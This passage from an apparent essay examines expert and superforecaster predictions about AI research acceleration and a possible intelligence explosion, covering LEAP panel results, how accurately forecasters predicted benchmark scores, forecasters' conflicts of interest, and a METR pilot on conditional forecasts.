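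### Forecasts of acceleration

Forecasting panels ask about more specific events, so that the answers can be checked later. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly questions AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). The forum post *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030 and 28% to a slow one. In the rapid scenario, AI shortens years of research to days or weeks. Finishing a three-year project in two weeks, for example, would mean working 78 times as fast.

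I wouldn't put much weight on the 23% as a measure of support for something close to a fast takeoff. The scenario combines much faster research with prize-worthy novels, new cures for cancer and AI that outdoes every human software engineer, so a forecaster who expects the faster research but mediocre novels has no obvious scenario to choose. It also describes what AI can do by 2030 without specifying whether AI got there by improving itself. In addition, one reader has argued that the summary misreports the answers to this question.

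LEAP's fourth wave, conducted in November and December 2025, was about AI research itself. The organisers wanted forecasts about whether AI that helps to develop AI would cause an explosion in capabilities. The highlights in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* mostly concern indirect signs of this:

- The median expert expected the value of top AI companies to rise from $14.2 million per employee to $20 million by the end of 2030.
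- The median expert expected large data centres to have a capacity of 92 gigawatts by then, up from 36 gigawatts in 2024.
- The median expert gave a 50% chance that by the end of 2032 at least three companies with five or fewer employees would each have been valued at $10 billion or more. By the end of 2027, the chance was only 5%.

The first forecast implies growth of about 7% a year and the second about 17%. Neither suggests that the median expert expected an explosion by 2030. But both are poor tests of a software explosion, which could happen on existing chips and might begin inside a company long before investors noticed. Forecasters also reached similar numbers for different reasons, so their agreement about the numbers doesn't mean that they agree about self-improvement. Some thought that high valuations and the rapid building of data centres signalled a bubble, while others expected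 AI agents to bring in much more revenue without more staff.

### How accurate are the forecasters?

Experts in the fourth wave also predicted how well the best AI would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, almost five years earlier than forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute had already found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

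The panel's forecasts did miss, but the miss looks more dramatic than it was. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 hard problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points. When the panel made its forecasts, the four best models had each solved one problem and had solved three different problems between them, while GPT-5.2 solved five.

Respondents to a survey about 2025 did better. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that their combined forecast was roughly right on benchmarks, though it underestimated the growth in AI companies' revenue. Their median date for human-level AI was 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains that the survey was partly meant to track a view of the future in which automated AI research causes a surge in capabilities. That purpose may have attracted people who already held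 the view.

Their success gives some reason to take forecasts of fast progress more seriously, but it doesn't test their beliefs about takeoff. A forecaster can predict next year's benchmark scores perfectly by extending the current trend and still be wrong about whether the trend will accelerate. Likewise, experts who underestimated benchmark scores may not have underestimated the chance of an intelligence explosion. Scores can rise quickly because companies hire more people and buy more chips, even if no improvement makes the next one easier.

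Experts have also both underestimated and overestimated what was possible in their fields. One of Kruel's readers mentioned Ernest Rutherford, who had split the atom but didn't believe that atoms could be used as a source of power, while Leo Szilard patented the nuclear chain reaction. Kruel answered with Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell, who had hoped to derive all of mathematics from a fixed set of axioms, which turned out to be impossible. Such examples are easy to find in hindsight for either side, so they mainly show that eminent researchers can be wrong about the future of their own field.

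People who work for AI companies have better information than most of Kruel's researchers had, because they can see unreleased models and internal experiments. They may also own shares in the company, which can attract money and staff more easily if people believe progress will keep accelerating. The Anthropic co-founder who said the company expected continued acceleration may well be right, but his forecast needs evidence that outsiders can check. Academics have less to gain from such a forecast, but they can have an interest in defending their own approach to AI, and they usually know less about what the leading laboratories are doing.

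A better survey would separate disagreements about what AI will be able to do from disagreements about what would happen next. METR (2025) tried this in a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, asking eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how much AI progress would accelerate under several hypothetical conditions. For example, two people might agree that AI will soon do a week of a researcher's work without help, but one might expect the pace of progress to double while the other expects it to rise by only 10%. If AI then reached that level, we could measure the pace and see who was closer. Eighteen people are too few to represent the field, but a larger panel could use the same method, and researchers could test its forecasts well before any takeoff.
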